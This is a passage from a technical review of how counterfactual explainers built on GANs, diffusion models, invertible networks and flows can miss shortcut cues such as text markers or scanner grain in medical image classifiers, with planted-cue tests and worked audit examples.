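The divergence is at most 0.35 for a weak cue with $\rho = 1$, but between 1.6 and 2.3 for a near-perfect shortcut with $\rho = 10$. The penalty for keeping a cue grows as the cue separates the classes more cleanly. An ordinary GAN has no such penalty, so the result applies mainly to explainers built on variational autoencoders.

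Yu and colleagues also visualized the lost pattern by adding a second decoder that learns, for each class, what the main reconstruction leaves out. An auditor could use the same idea to see a shortcut that the explainer cannot generate.

A high AUC on residuals is still ambiguous, because residuals contain traces of everything the generator reproduced imperfectly. A network might recognise pneumonia from the faint outline of cloudy lungs that the generator drew almost correctly. *R²BD* (2026), a method for detecting generated images, similarly finds that raw residuals mix real-world detail with general reconstruction noise, and that after a single reconstruction the residuals of real and generated images look much alike. Training the new network to predict the reconstruction gap instead of the diagnosis ties the test more closely to the classifier under study. An AUC near 0.5 is also ambiguous,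 because a generator that copies everything leaves a blank residual.

### Classification Accuracy Score

The opposite experiment trains a classifier on what the generator keeps. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, replaced every image in ImageNet's training set with a generated image of the same class, trained a classifier on the result and tested it on real photographs. Its accuracy is the Classification Accuracy Score (CAS). These are their results at 256 × 256 pixels, where lower truncation values mean less varied images:

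| Training images | CAS | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.09% | 2.47 |
| Real photographs redrawn by VQ-VAE-2 | 69.90% | 8.69 |
| New images from VQ-VAE-2 | 54.83% | 38.05 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.5 | 42.65% | 11.78 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.0 | 39.07% | 7.42 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.5 | 15.66% | 14.37 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.2 | 5.11% | 20.75 |

BigGAN-deep was one of the best GANs of its time, but a classifier trained on its images was far less accurate on real photographs than one trained on real photographs. Its accuracy was 0% for four classes (balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener and spatula). A developer relying on FID would have chosen wrongly, because BigGAN-deep at a truncation of 1.0 has a better FID than both the same GAN at 1.5 and VQ-VAE-2's reconstructions, which look nearly identical to the originals.

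Later generators have closed most of the gap. *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023) reports a CAS of 69.24% for a fine-tuned Imagen diffusion model.

For an explainer that starts from real images, the score on reconstructions is more relevant than the score on new images. VQ-VAE-2 scores 15 points better on reconstructions, so these retain much of what its new images lack.

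CAS measures the overall loss of accuracy, so it can easily miss a single cue. If a marker appears on 2% of the films, erasing it can lower accuracy by at most two points, provided the other films are unaffected. Accuracy may not fall at all, because a classifier trained on images without markers may learn to use the lungs instead and do just as well. Ravuri and Vinyals add that a generator that memorised its training set would get a perfect score.

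### How to plant a cue

In a planted-cue experiment, the auditor adds a marker to many images of one class, trains a classifier on the altered data and runs the explainer on that classifier. Unlike the other tests, this gives the auditor a cue that the explainer should certainly reveal.

The first step after training is to add and remove the marker on real test images to check that the classifier uses it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) found that a classifier's reliance on a shortcut depends on how strongly the shortcut correlates with the label in training. A faint or weakly correlated marker may have no effect on the classifier, in which case the explainer should leave it unchanged.

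The auditor next uses the generator to redraw images that have the marker and checks whether the marker is still there. If it is, the auditor generates counterfactual images and checks whether any of them add, remove or change the marker. Without this second check, a generator that only copies the marker would pass.

Software can do part of this comparison. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses a mask that gives each pixel a value of 1 if it belongs to the features that ought to matter and −1 if it doesn't. It multiplies each value by the size of that pixel's change and checks the sign of the total. An auditor could give the value 1 to the planted marker instead, but would do better to compare the average change inside the marker with the average change outside it. In a 4,096-pixel picture, deleting a 25-pixel marker adds 25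 to the total if each of its pixels changes by 1. An invisible change of 0.01 in each of the other 4,071 pixels subtracts about 41, so the total would be negative, which would suggest that the marker hardly mattered.

A generator trained before anyone planted the marker has probably never seen one and will fail to show it for that reason. If the auditor retrains the generator on the altered data, the experiment tests the training procedure rather than the generator that produced the original explanations. The planted marker should also be about as rare, as small and as closely tied to the label as the suspected one, because a CycleGAN most easily reveals a marker that separates the classes perfectly, as the COVID-19 films showed.

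### Three markers on chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, planted three artifacts in chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanting edge that hides part of the lower image. They added one type at a time to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the training X-rays with an enlarged heart, and to none of the others. The classifiers' AUC on test X-rays with the same artifact rose with this percentage, to almost 1.

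The researchers then measured how well six explanation methods located the artifact. Their main score was the share of the artifact's pixels among the 10% of pixels the explanation marked as most important. They calculated it only on films where adding or removing the artifact reversed the classifier's prediction, which guarantees that the classifier was using the artifact.

The six methods included Gifsplanation, the autoencoder explainer of Cohen and colleagues, but SHAP and Attri-Net gave the best results. SHAP hides patches of the real image and records how the output changes, so it needs no generator. It was excellent at finding the tag but struggled with the bright lines. Only Attri-Net highlighted the lines in a way a person could interpret.

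Attri-Net succeeded even though it contains a GAN. The GAN draws a map of changes for each disease, and a simple classifier makes its prediction from those maps alone, so it cannot use a cue that the GAN does not draw. This design removes the blind spot only for classifiers built this way and does not help explain a classifier that already exists.

The study does not establish why Gifsplanation did worse than the best-scoring methods. It does not report whether Gifsplanation's autoencoder could redraw the three artifacts, so the cause could be the autoencoder's range, the search or the way the score treats the output. The study does show why a control is useful. Guided Backpropagation, a heat-map method, scored similarly whether or not the training data contained the artifact. It was highlighting the artifact even when the classifier had never learned to use it.

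### Surgical markings on synthetic skin

*DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested a GAN explainer on more than 2,600 artificial pictures of skin lesions. A lesion counted as melanoma if it was large, asymmetrical, jagged or multicoloured. Surgical markings appeared more often on the melanomas, as they do in real clinics, but did not affect the correct answer.

DISSECT produces several series of counterfactual images, each meant to vary a different property. An extra network takes an image before and after an edit and predicts which series the edit belongs to. The generator's loss rises when the prediction is wrong, which penalises the generator for producing two series that change the same thing. The researchers compared DISSECT with a version of Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration that could also produce several series but had no such network.

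In the published examples, DISSECT varied the surgical markings separately from asymmetry, jagged borders and uneven colour. The comparison method repeated one vague change in every series. Both used the same basic generator design, so DISSECT probably did better because it was pushed to find distinct changes, not because it could generate a wider range of images. The evidence is a set of example pictures, with no count of how often the markings appeared.

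Common quality scores barely reflected the failure. The classifier produced the intended output for 95.3% of the comparison method's images, against 97.8% for DISSECT, and the comparison method's FID was slightly better (24.3 against 27.5). The researchers also used the idea behind CAS, training a classifier on each explainer's images and testing it on the original ones. Accuracy was 81.0% for DISSECT and 74.3% for the comparison method, compared with over 95% for a classifier trained on the original images.

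In another experiment, that score was almost the same for a better explainer and a worse one. Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained a smile classifier on celebrity photographs in which every smiling person had blond hair or bangs and nobody else did. DISSECT, which revealed both shortcuts, scored 91.9%, and the comparison method, which revealed only one combined change, scored 91.8%.

### Planted cues in recent diffusion explainers

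A planted cue can be almost too easy for a generative model to draw. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) put a black dot with a radius of 9 pixels in the centre of 90% of the pneumonia X-rays and a few of the healthy ones. When *DeCoDEx* (2024) planted the same dot in CheXpert, an ordinary diffusion explainer mostly changed the dot. A high-contrast dot that is always in the same place is much easier to draw than a scanner's grain.

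Bender, Kunz and colleagues used a more natural cue, the jet of water that often appears in photographs of fireboats. They filtered real training photographs so that the jet predicted "fireboat" rather than "lifeboat". They wanted to know whether their explainer, which can edit 6,144 properties of an image, would identify the jet as a property that the classifier used.

The jet ranked first, but many of its predicted effects were lost when the explainer drew the images. Calculations on the compact representation predicted that changing the jet would flip 444 verdicts, but the real classifier changed its verdict on only 109 of the drawn images. The researchers then converted those images back into the compact representation to check that the jet had changed in the intended direction, and 92 passed. Another property had the second most predicted flips, 309, but only 4 passed, so an auditor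 who counted predicted flips would have badly overrated it.

The set-up favoured the explainer because the researchers used one of the 6,144 properties to select the photographs, which guaranteed that the explainer could edit the cue. They describe the experiment as a check of the ranking, not as a discovery.

Tests on synthetic squares suggest that one training run is not enough. The classifier could use the brightness of the square or of the background, and each explainer made two counterfactuals per image. A diversity score near 100 means that the two counterfactuals changed unrelated things. Over four runs, the two best explainers averaged 73.3 and 66.1, with standard deviations of 42.4 and 38.3. These figures would fit three runs with high scores and one close to zero. Since both explainers' scores fit this pattern, the classifier in the low-scoring run may have used only one of the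 two cues, so there was no second cue to show.

### Intervening on real images

Direct intervention tests the classifier without the explainer. The auditor changes the suspected cue on a real image and runs the classifier again. If the score changes, the classifier responds to the cue, whatever its explanations show.

Pasting and masking can introduce artifacts. A pasted marker may have a visible seam, and a grey box over a marker may affect the classifier because it has never seen a grey box. A control with patches of the same size, as in the marker swap on COVID-19 X-rays, shows how much of the effect comes from altering the image. It is better to both paste markers onto films without them and cover markers on films that have them, since most such artifacts would not change the score in opposite directions.

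Frequency filtering is less specific. Removing the finest detail from a film removes the scanner's grain but also the edges of small blood vessels, so a change in the score shows only that the classifier uses something in that frequency band. If a scanner's pattern stays at the same pixels, the auditor can isolate it more precisely by averaging the fine detail of many films from that scanner, which blurs out the patients' anatomy. The auditor can then add the pattern to films from another scanner.

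Some properties are impossible to paste into an image, such as the direction from which an X-ray was taken. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) uses a generator to alter this view and checks whether the output of a classifier for fluid around the lungs changes. The change rate was 0.593 for a classifier trained on the most biased data and fell to 0.115 after the researchers added films with altered views to the training set. Ordinary test accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the test films had the same bias. But the generator may alter more than the view, so this test gives weaker evidence than pasting in a marker.

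All these interventions require somebody to suspect a cue first, and software offers limited help with finding candidates. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested a method that groups heat maps by similarity to reveal a classifier's different strategies, and found that it performed poorly with complex features and with very rare combinations of cue and label.

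### An invented audit

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor takes 400 X-rays that a classifier labels positive and passes them through the explainer's encoder and generator without editing them. The classifier labels 120 of the reconstructions negative, and 110 of those 120 have a text marker in the original X-ray.

Of the 120 films that lost their positive verdict, 110 had a marker. This would be weak evidence that the classifier relies on markers if nearly all 400 films had one. But if only 28 of the other 280 films have a marker, then 110 of the 138 films with a marker lost their positive verdict (80%), compared with 10 of the 262 films without one (4%).

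The classifier might still be responding to something other than the marker. Films with markers may come from one hospital, and the generator may have erased that hospital's image grain along with the marker. To check this, the auditor pastes a marker onto real films that have none. The marker raises the score by an average of 1.8 in log odds, while a blank patch of the same size has no measurable effect, so the classifier does respond to the marker.

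Finally, the auditor passes both versions of each film, with and without the pasted marker, through the generator. Writing $R(x)$ for the reconstruction and $x_m$ for the film with the marker, the two comparisons are

$$f(x_m) - f(x) = 1.8, \qquad f(R(x_m)) - f(R(x)) = 0.1$$

An artifact that shifts both reconstructions equally cancels out of the second difference. The generator has removed about 94% of the marker's effect, so an explainer that starts from these reconstructions will have little or none of the marker to edit.

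An effect of 1.8 is enough to explain many of the lost verdicts. Without the marker, a film with a score of 1.2 would drop to −0.6, and its probability would fall from 0.77 to 0.35. A film with a score of 3 would drop to 1.2 and remain positive, so the 28 films that kept their verdict may have lost the marker too.

Other results would have led to different conclusions:

| Effect of pasting on real films | Effect after reconstruction | Do any edits change the marker? | Conclusion |
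|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.1 | Not yet tested | The marker is an erased cue |
| 1.8 | 1.7 | No | The marker is a copied cue |
| 1.8 | 1.7 | Yes | The explainer can show the marker |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Not relevant | The classifier hardly uses the marker |

The audit doesn't rule out that the generator can draw the marker from a code that the encoder never finds, in which case a better search would help. Ten films without a marker also lost their verdict, perhaps because of artifacts or because the generator erased a second cue.

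### How much a silent explanation is worth

An explanation is silent about a cue if none of its pictures visibly changes it. Let $p$ be the probability, before looking at any explanation, that the classifier uses the cue. Let $q$ be the chance that the explainer can draw changes in it, and $s$ the chance that a viewer then sees such a change if the classifier uses the cue. If the explainer never shows a cue that the classifier ignores, Bayes' rule gives

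$$P(\text{used} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{p\,(1 - qs)}{1 - p\,qs}$$

Take a prior of 30% and an 80% chance of seeing the cue if the explainer can draw it.

| Chance that the explainer can draw the cue | Probability that the classifier uses it, after silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8% |
| 75% | 15% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 25% | 26% |
| 0% | 30% |

If the explainer can certainly draw the cue, the cue's absence from the explanations is strong evidence that the classifier does not use it. If there is only a one-in-four chance that the explainer can draw the cue, its absence lowers the probability that the classifier uses it only slightly, from 30% to 26%.

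Looking at more images does not help much in the second case. Even if thousands of images raised $s$ to 100%, the probability would fall only to 24%, because an explainer that cannot draw the marker fails on every film. An auditor who treated each image that doesn't show the marker as independent evidence would soon be unjustifiably almost certain.

Assuming no false alarms makes a cue's absence from the explanation seem slightly more informative than it is. If the explainer showed an unused cue 10% of the time, the two main results would be 9% and 28%. If the classifier guides the generator's training, $q$ should be the chance that the generator can draw the cue given that the classifier uses it. This chance may be higher than for an ordinary generator.

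Planted cues can be used to estimate $qs$ instead of guessing it. If an explainer revealed a realistic planted marker in 12 of 20 independent runs (again an invented figure), $qs$ would be about 0.6. If the explainer then did not reveal a similar marker, the probability that the classifier uses that marker would fall from 30% to about 15%.

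## Explainers that use a different generator or none

Newer explainers replace the GAN with a diffusion model, an invertible network or a flow, mostly to produce better images or work faster, and one uses no generator. Many can show a wider range of image features than a GAN can, but each can miss cues in its own way.

### How a diffusion model edits an image

A diffusion explainer adds random noise to an image, then removes it in many small steps while the classifier steers the result. If $x$ is the original and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise, the noisy image is

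$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 toward 0 as the noise grows. A network trained on many images estimates the noise, which also gives an estimate of the clean image. The explainer runs the classifier on a clean estimate, computes which changes would bring the output closer to the target, and shifts the next step slightly in that direction. Broad shapes survive the noise, but the network has to redraw much of the fine detail from what it learned in training.

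The noise has as many values as the image, so a short latent code no longer limits which images can be produced. Any image is possible in principle, but some are extremely improbable. Whether a cue remains detectable in the noise depends on its strength $a$ and the number of pixels $n$ it covers. When image and noise have equal weight, an ideal network for detecting that exact cue would have a signal-to-noise ratio of $a\sqrt{n}$. On a scale from −1 to 1, a letter with a strength of 1 on 25 pixels gives a ratio of 5. A scanner pattern of one grey level has a strength of 0.0078, which gives a ratio of 8 on a film of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels but only 1.8 at 224 × 224, a common size for these explainers. At the smaller size, even an ideal network often couldn't determine with confidence whether the film had the pattern.

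### Adding and removing a named shortcut

*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* introduced FastDiME, a faster version of the explainer DiME. At every step, DiME runs a second, complete denoising process to get a clean image for the classifier. FastDiME instead uses the denoising network's immediate estimate of that image, which cut the time for 1,000 faces from about 12 hours to 46 minutes.

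The researchers also steered the generator with a network that recognises a suspected shortcut, such as a pacemaker, instead of with the classifier under study. The generator then added or removed the pacemaker, and the researchers compared the disease classifier's outputs on the two versions of the image. Like the marker swap on the COVID-19 films, this is a direct intervention, but it works for objects that are hard to cut and paste.

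To test the method, they trained classifiers on data in which the shortcut appeared in 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased images and in 0%, 25% or 50% of the healthy ones, respectively. The table shows the average size of the change in the predicted probability when the generator added or removed the shortcut.

| Disease and shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
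| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Skin cancer, ruler | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The changes grow with the bias in the training data, as they should. But even the heart classifier trained on balanced data, where a pacemaker carried no information about the label, changed its output by 0.12. Those changes went in both directions and averaged close to zero, so they are probably side effects of the editing. An auditor who found a change of 0.15 without knowing this baseline could easily overestimate its importance.

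For the most biased classifier, adding a chest drain raised the predicted probability by 0.22 on average, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. This difference would arise if the generator left traces of the removed drains, although the classifier may also have found other signs on films with real drains.

Someone must first suspect the shortcut and label enough images to train a network to recognise it. The generator may also change signs of disease that tend to accompany the shortcut. To limit this, the researchers trained the recognisers for the medical data on diseased images only. They also added a mask that restores the original image wherever the edit has changed little. The mask suits a small, distinct object such as a pacemaker. A faint change across the whole film would fall below the mask's threshold if another change was much larger, so the mask could copy a scanner's grain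 back from the original image. The researchers designed FastDiME for localised shortcuts and left other kinds to future work.

### Radiologists check the displayed shortcuts

Han, Žigutytė and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-Based Radiologic Image Interpretation Using Generative Pretraining*, asked radiologists to check the shortcuts that their diffusion explainer displayed. The system, DiffChest, learned from 497,215 chest X-rays without labels. Its encoder compresses each X-ray into a code $z$ of 512 numbers, and its diffusion model redraws the X-ray with this code as a guide. The classifier is a single layer that gives each of the 512 numbers a weight. To show how an X-ray would look with a certain disease, DiffChest adds a multiple of that disease's weights $w$ to the code,

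$$z^* = z + 0.3\,w$$

and redraws the X-ray.

This classifier receives only $z$, so it cannot use a cue that is missing from $z$. Attri-Net, which did well in the test with three planted artifacts, has a similar safeguard, but it too explains only its own classifier. A cue that is in $z$ could still fail to change in the picture. The redrawing also starts from a noise image computed from the original X-ray, and that image may preserve a marker however $z$ is changed.

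Radiologists first looked through generated X-rays for features unrelated to the target disease, such as surgical wires in the breastbone, drainage tubes, cables and catheters. Three radiologists then searched real X-rays for these features. They found at least one on 24 of 30 X-rays labeled with heart insufficiency, 12 of 30 with pleural effusion and 4 of 30 with an enlarged heart. They agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of at least 0.73 for every diagnosis.

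The displayed devices therefore occur in the data. It is less certain that they predict the labels, because the published tables cover only X-rays that have the diagnosis. Cables appear on 13% of films with an enlarged heart, but they would not help a classifier if they also appeared on 13% of the other films. The check also began with features that DiffChest had displayed, so it could not reveal any that DiffChest had missed. Han and colleagues mention metal side markers as a known shortcut, but markers are not among the features they typically found. DiffChest works at 256 × 256 pixels, well below clinical resolution, which may make the small letters on markers harder to draw.

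### Small text in latent diffusion models

Many large diffusion models work on compressed images and rely on an autoencoder's decoder to produce the full picture, which again limits the images they can produce. In the experiment by Adamkiewicz and colleagues, this kind of autoencoder damaged fine detail far more than broad structure.

Image compression can also damage letters. In *TokBench*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) passed clear images of text and faces through a range of autoencoders and other image compressors, then ran text and face recognition software on the results. Modern systems still had trouble preserving text and faces, especially small ones, and the usual quality measures did not reflect the damage. The problem is still current. *RoAR-VAE* (2026) proposes a new autoencoder for diffusion models, tests it on the same benchmark and scores small text separately.

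These tests cover only reconstruction. An autoencoder that turns an R into an illegible smudge could still preserve enough of it to influence a classifier. The viewer would then see the smudge change without knowing what it represented.

High resolution can make up for some of the loss. *SCE-LITE-HQ* searches the compressed space of Stable Diffusion 3 and generates faces at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. In one published example, it changed both the hair and the eyes of a person whom the classifier had labeled blond. Blue eyes are associated with blond hair in the data, so eye colour is a plausible shortcut. FastDiME, which had to shrink the photograph first, showed no change in the eyes. The researchers attribute this to the lower resolution, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

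A generator trained on broader data may also help. For tissue images in which the source hospital predicted cancer, SCE-LITE-HQ used a pretrained diffusion model for pathology. Retraining the classifier with SCE-LITE-HQ's counterfactuals eliminated 47.9% of the errors, compared with 22.2% for the older SCE, whose generator the researchers had trained on the biased data. They attribute the improvement to the more diverse training data. Neither experiment involved text or a scanner's grain.

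### Invertible networks

An invertible network $h$ converts an image into a code with as many numbers as the image, and running it backward recovers the image exactly:

$$h^{-1}(h(x)) = x$$

Reconstruction loses nothing, so no cues are erased and the reconstruction gap is zero for every classifier. In the linear case, $A$ becomes a square matrix whose columns span the whole space of images, so $w_\perp = 0$.

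A search can still pass over a cue. Training usually gives every number in the code a similar spread, so a feature that varies little among real films gets a small column in $A$. Suppose lung opacity has a column of size 1 and a scanner's grain has one of size 0.01, while the classifier's weights are 1 for opacity and 4 for grain. A gradient step then changes the image by

$$\eta\,AA^\top w = \eta \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.0001 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix} = \eta \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.0004 \end{pmatrix}$$

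The lungs change 2,500 times as much as the grain, although the classifier gives the grain four times as much weight. The viewer will see only the change in the lungs, even though the grain is in the range.

Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *ECINN*, avoided this search by making the classifier itself invertible. Their classifier converts an image into a code and chooses the class whose mean code is nearest. To turn an image of class $p$ into one of class $q$, ECINN computes

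$$\hat x = h^{-1}\big(h(x) + \alpha\,(\bar\mu_q - \bar\mu_p)\big)$$

where $\bar\mu_p$ and $\bar\mu_q$ are the average codes of the images that the classifier assigns to each class. With two classes, the verdict depends only on how far the code lies along the line between the two means. ECINN moves the code along almost exactly that line, so it changes everything the classifier measures. It also changes all of it at once, and a viewer can easily overlook a small cue beside a large one.

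The researchers tested ECINN by giving handwritten digits random labels and marking each label with a white dot at one of ten pixels in the top left corner. The classifier made no errors, so it must have used the dot. In the published examples, ECINN moved the dot to the correct pixel and left the digit alone. At the decision boundary, where both classes are equally likely, the dot almost disappeared. The ten pixels make up just over 1% of the picture, so ECINN can reveal a small cue, at least when the cue is bright and the classifier uses nothing else.

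Faces were harder for ECINN, which had trouble opening and closing mouths and sometimes left artifacts. But it did reveal an unintended cue in a lipstick classifier. The changes it made for that classifier covered the whole face and closely resembled those for a makeup classifier.

ECINN cannot explain an ordinary classifier, because such a classifier discards most of the information in an image and so has no exact inverse. An auditor could instead search the latent space of a separate invertible generator, but according to SCE-LITE-HQ, such generators limit what the explainer can express and scale poorly to high resolution.

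### Flows on codes and flows on pixels

A flow moves an image along a learned path, and following the path backward undoes the move, apart from small numerical errors. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses this to change an image's class. It runs the flow backward with the image's current label, which removes what is typical of that class, and then forward with the target label. Several small steps of this kind keep more of the original image than one large step.

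LeapFactual's flow moves the code $z$ of a second generator $g$, either a variational autoencoder or a GAN such as StyleGAN3, rather than acting on pixels. Every image it returns has the form $g(z)$, so it can only return images that $g$ can produce. Although the flow can recover a code exactly, it can't recover a marker that was lost when the image was encoded.

LeapFactual also takes its starting label from $f(g(z))$, the classifier's prediction for the reconstruction. As in the marker example, a reconstruction that has lost its marker may already have the requested label, and the method then changes almost nothing.

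The published experiments would not reveal this problem. On handwritten digits, 98.7% of the counterfactuals received the target label, compared with 82.8% for a gradient search in the same autoencoder. But the researchers measured similarity to the reconstructions, so anything the autoencoder had lost did not affect the similarity score. StyleGAN3 generated the faces in their high-resolution experiment, so these images were within the generator's range.

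An optional last stage pushes the image past the decision boundary until it looks typical of its new class. Cao and colleagues tested this stage by adding counterfactuals to the training data of a galaxy classifier. Images from the last stage raised the classifier's accuracy from 81.1% to 82.4%, while images made without it lowered accuracy to 79.7%. The stage makes changes larger and easier to see, which helps someone looking for shortcuts, but some of those changes may not have been needed to change the classifier's decision.

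*CounterFlow* changes the pixels of the real image directly. It needs no decoder, so no reconstruction step can erase a marker, but it could still leave the marker in place if altering something else is enough to change the classifier's prediction. It uses a variational autoencoder only in training, to help pair each image with a similar one from the target class. Its counterfactuals reached the target class in 99.6% of cases on handwritten digits and 100% on CIFAR-10, but those images measure at most 32 × 32 pixels, and the experiments did not include a planted shortcut.

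### Borrowing pixel values instead of generating them

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* describes an explainer that uses no generator. It turns an image the classifier labels healthy into one it labels diseased, using pixel values from images already classified as diseased.

The preparation uses a program called ReX, which covers different parts of a diseased image and records when the classification changes. ReX then extracts a small set of pixels that is enough for the classifier to label the image "diseased" when everything else is covered. In the version that worked best, covering only those pixels must also change the classification. The researchers call this set a complete explanation and store one for every diseased image in a reference collection.

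To explain a healthy image, the method finds the most similar diseased image in the collection and lists the pixel values in that image's stored explanation. It places a small rectangle on the healthy image, at the centre of the stored explanation or at a spot a doctor chooses. It then moves each pixel in the rectangle in steps toward the nearest value on the list and runs the classifier after each step. If the classification does not change, it tries a larger rectangle. Once the classification changes, it smooths the outline.

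The researchers tested it on 560 brain scans and 277 skin images. They counted a result as a success only if the classifier's prediction changed and the new image stayed within a set distance of the original.

- On brain scans, the method reached a success rate of 85% at distances where both GANterfactual, the explainer of Mertes and colleagues, and a diffusion explainer did worse. The GAN did flip most verdicts, but its pictures were very different from the originals.
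- On skin images, it reached 67% and again did best at small distances. When the researchers allowed larger distances, the GAN and the diffusion model overtook it.

The GAN's brain scans were also unusually similar to one another, which suggests that it had learned to make much the same change for every patient. But the comparison may be unfair to the generators, because they ran with default settings on small datasets (the brain scans came from 110 patients) and because a score that rewards small edits favors a method that edits a small rectangle.

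Working without a generator avoids its blind spots but introduces others. The method sorts the borrowed values and removes duplicates, so it transfers their brightness or colour but not their arrangement. It could turn a patch of film as white as a marker, but it could not copy the shape of an R or a scanner's grain.

The stored explanations can be incomplete too. In the example with 3 points for very cloudy lungs and 2 for a letter, the lungs alone are enough for a positive verdict, so the smallest sufficient set for a film with both leaves out the letter. The collection would include the letter only if it had films where the positive verdict depends on it, such as one with slightly cloudy lungs. The researchers acknowledge that a narrow reference collection limits the changes the method can find.

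The method needs no training, but ReX has to run the classifier many times on every reference image and repeat those runs for each new classifier. Each explanation then needs at most one run per combination of rectangle and borrowed value, so 10 rectangles and 200 values would require up to 2,000 runs. The published method also works in only one direction, from healthy to diseased.

### Does an explanation have to look realistic?

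Bender and colleagues say that a counterfactual explanation should show a change that is "plausible in practice", which guards against adversarial noise. When they removed the diffusion model from their explainer SCE and repeated the test on synthetic squares, a second network trained to imitate the classifier confirmed only 41.4% of the prediction flips, down from 96.1%. Retraining removed 32.8% of the classifier's errors, down from 93.4%.

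*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* objects that a generator explains one black box with another, so the user cannot tell which parts of an explanation come from the generator and which from the classifier. It argues that an audit should reveal when a small change with no medical meaning makes the classifier report a tumour.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Bender and colleagues prefer an ugly picture that correctly reveals a cue to a beautiful one that does not. They also warn that a generator is not enough, because a classifier can respond to meaningless variations even among realistic images. Neither side wants to hide cues that lack medical meaning. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, which also works with counterfactuals, treats a change in a feature that does not cause the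 label as a possible sign of a shortcut.

A wider range lets in both real shortcuts and meaningless noise. Suppose the film with nearly clear lungs and a marker, which scores 2.5, measures 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Erasing the marker changes 1,000 pixels by 1 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowers the score by 4. The faint pattern from the earlier example, which changes each pixel by one grey level, lowers it by 4.1.

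| What the explainer can change | Smallest squared change that flips the verdict | Average squared change | Average absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs only | None | – | – |
| Lungs and marker | The marker disappears | 0.00095 | 0.00095 |
| Every pixel | The faint pattern appears | 0.000015 | 0.0039 |

For simplicity, the table considers only complete changes, not a partly faded marker. Adding the marker to the range turns a failed explanation into a correct one. Adding everything else makes the explanation useless again. The explainer could draw the film without its marker, but it adds noise instead because the penalty for noise is about 60 times smaller than for erasing the marker.

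An explainer that penalises absolute change would erase the marker rather than add the noise, because the total absolute change is only a quarter as large. SCE and FastDiME both include such a penalty, which favours changes confined to a few pixels. But if the real shortcut were a scanner's grain of one grey level, removing it would change the image by exactly as much as adding the noise, and no penalty on size could separate the two.

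As another defence, SCE and SCE-LITE-HQ guide their search with a smoothed imitation of the classifier, trained partly on adversarial images. On a classifier for blond hair, this raised the share of SCE-LITE-HQ's flips that also changed a smoothed network's prediction from 44.4% to 86.7%. But smoothing may also remove a real response to fine texture, and nothing would then guide the search to change that texture.

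Checking whether the edits also flip the prediction of a second classifier trained on the same films is a better way to tell grain from noise, because that classifier would probably have learned to use the grain too. One could test the method without a generator the same way. Its evaluation measures whether the prediction changed and how close the new image is to the original, so it can't rule out that some of the small edits exploit quirks of a single network.
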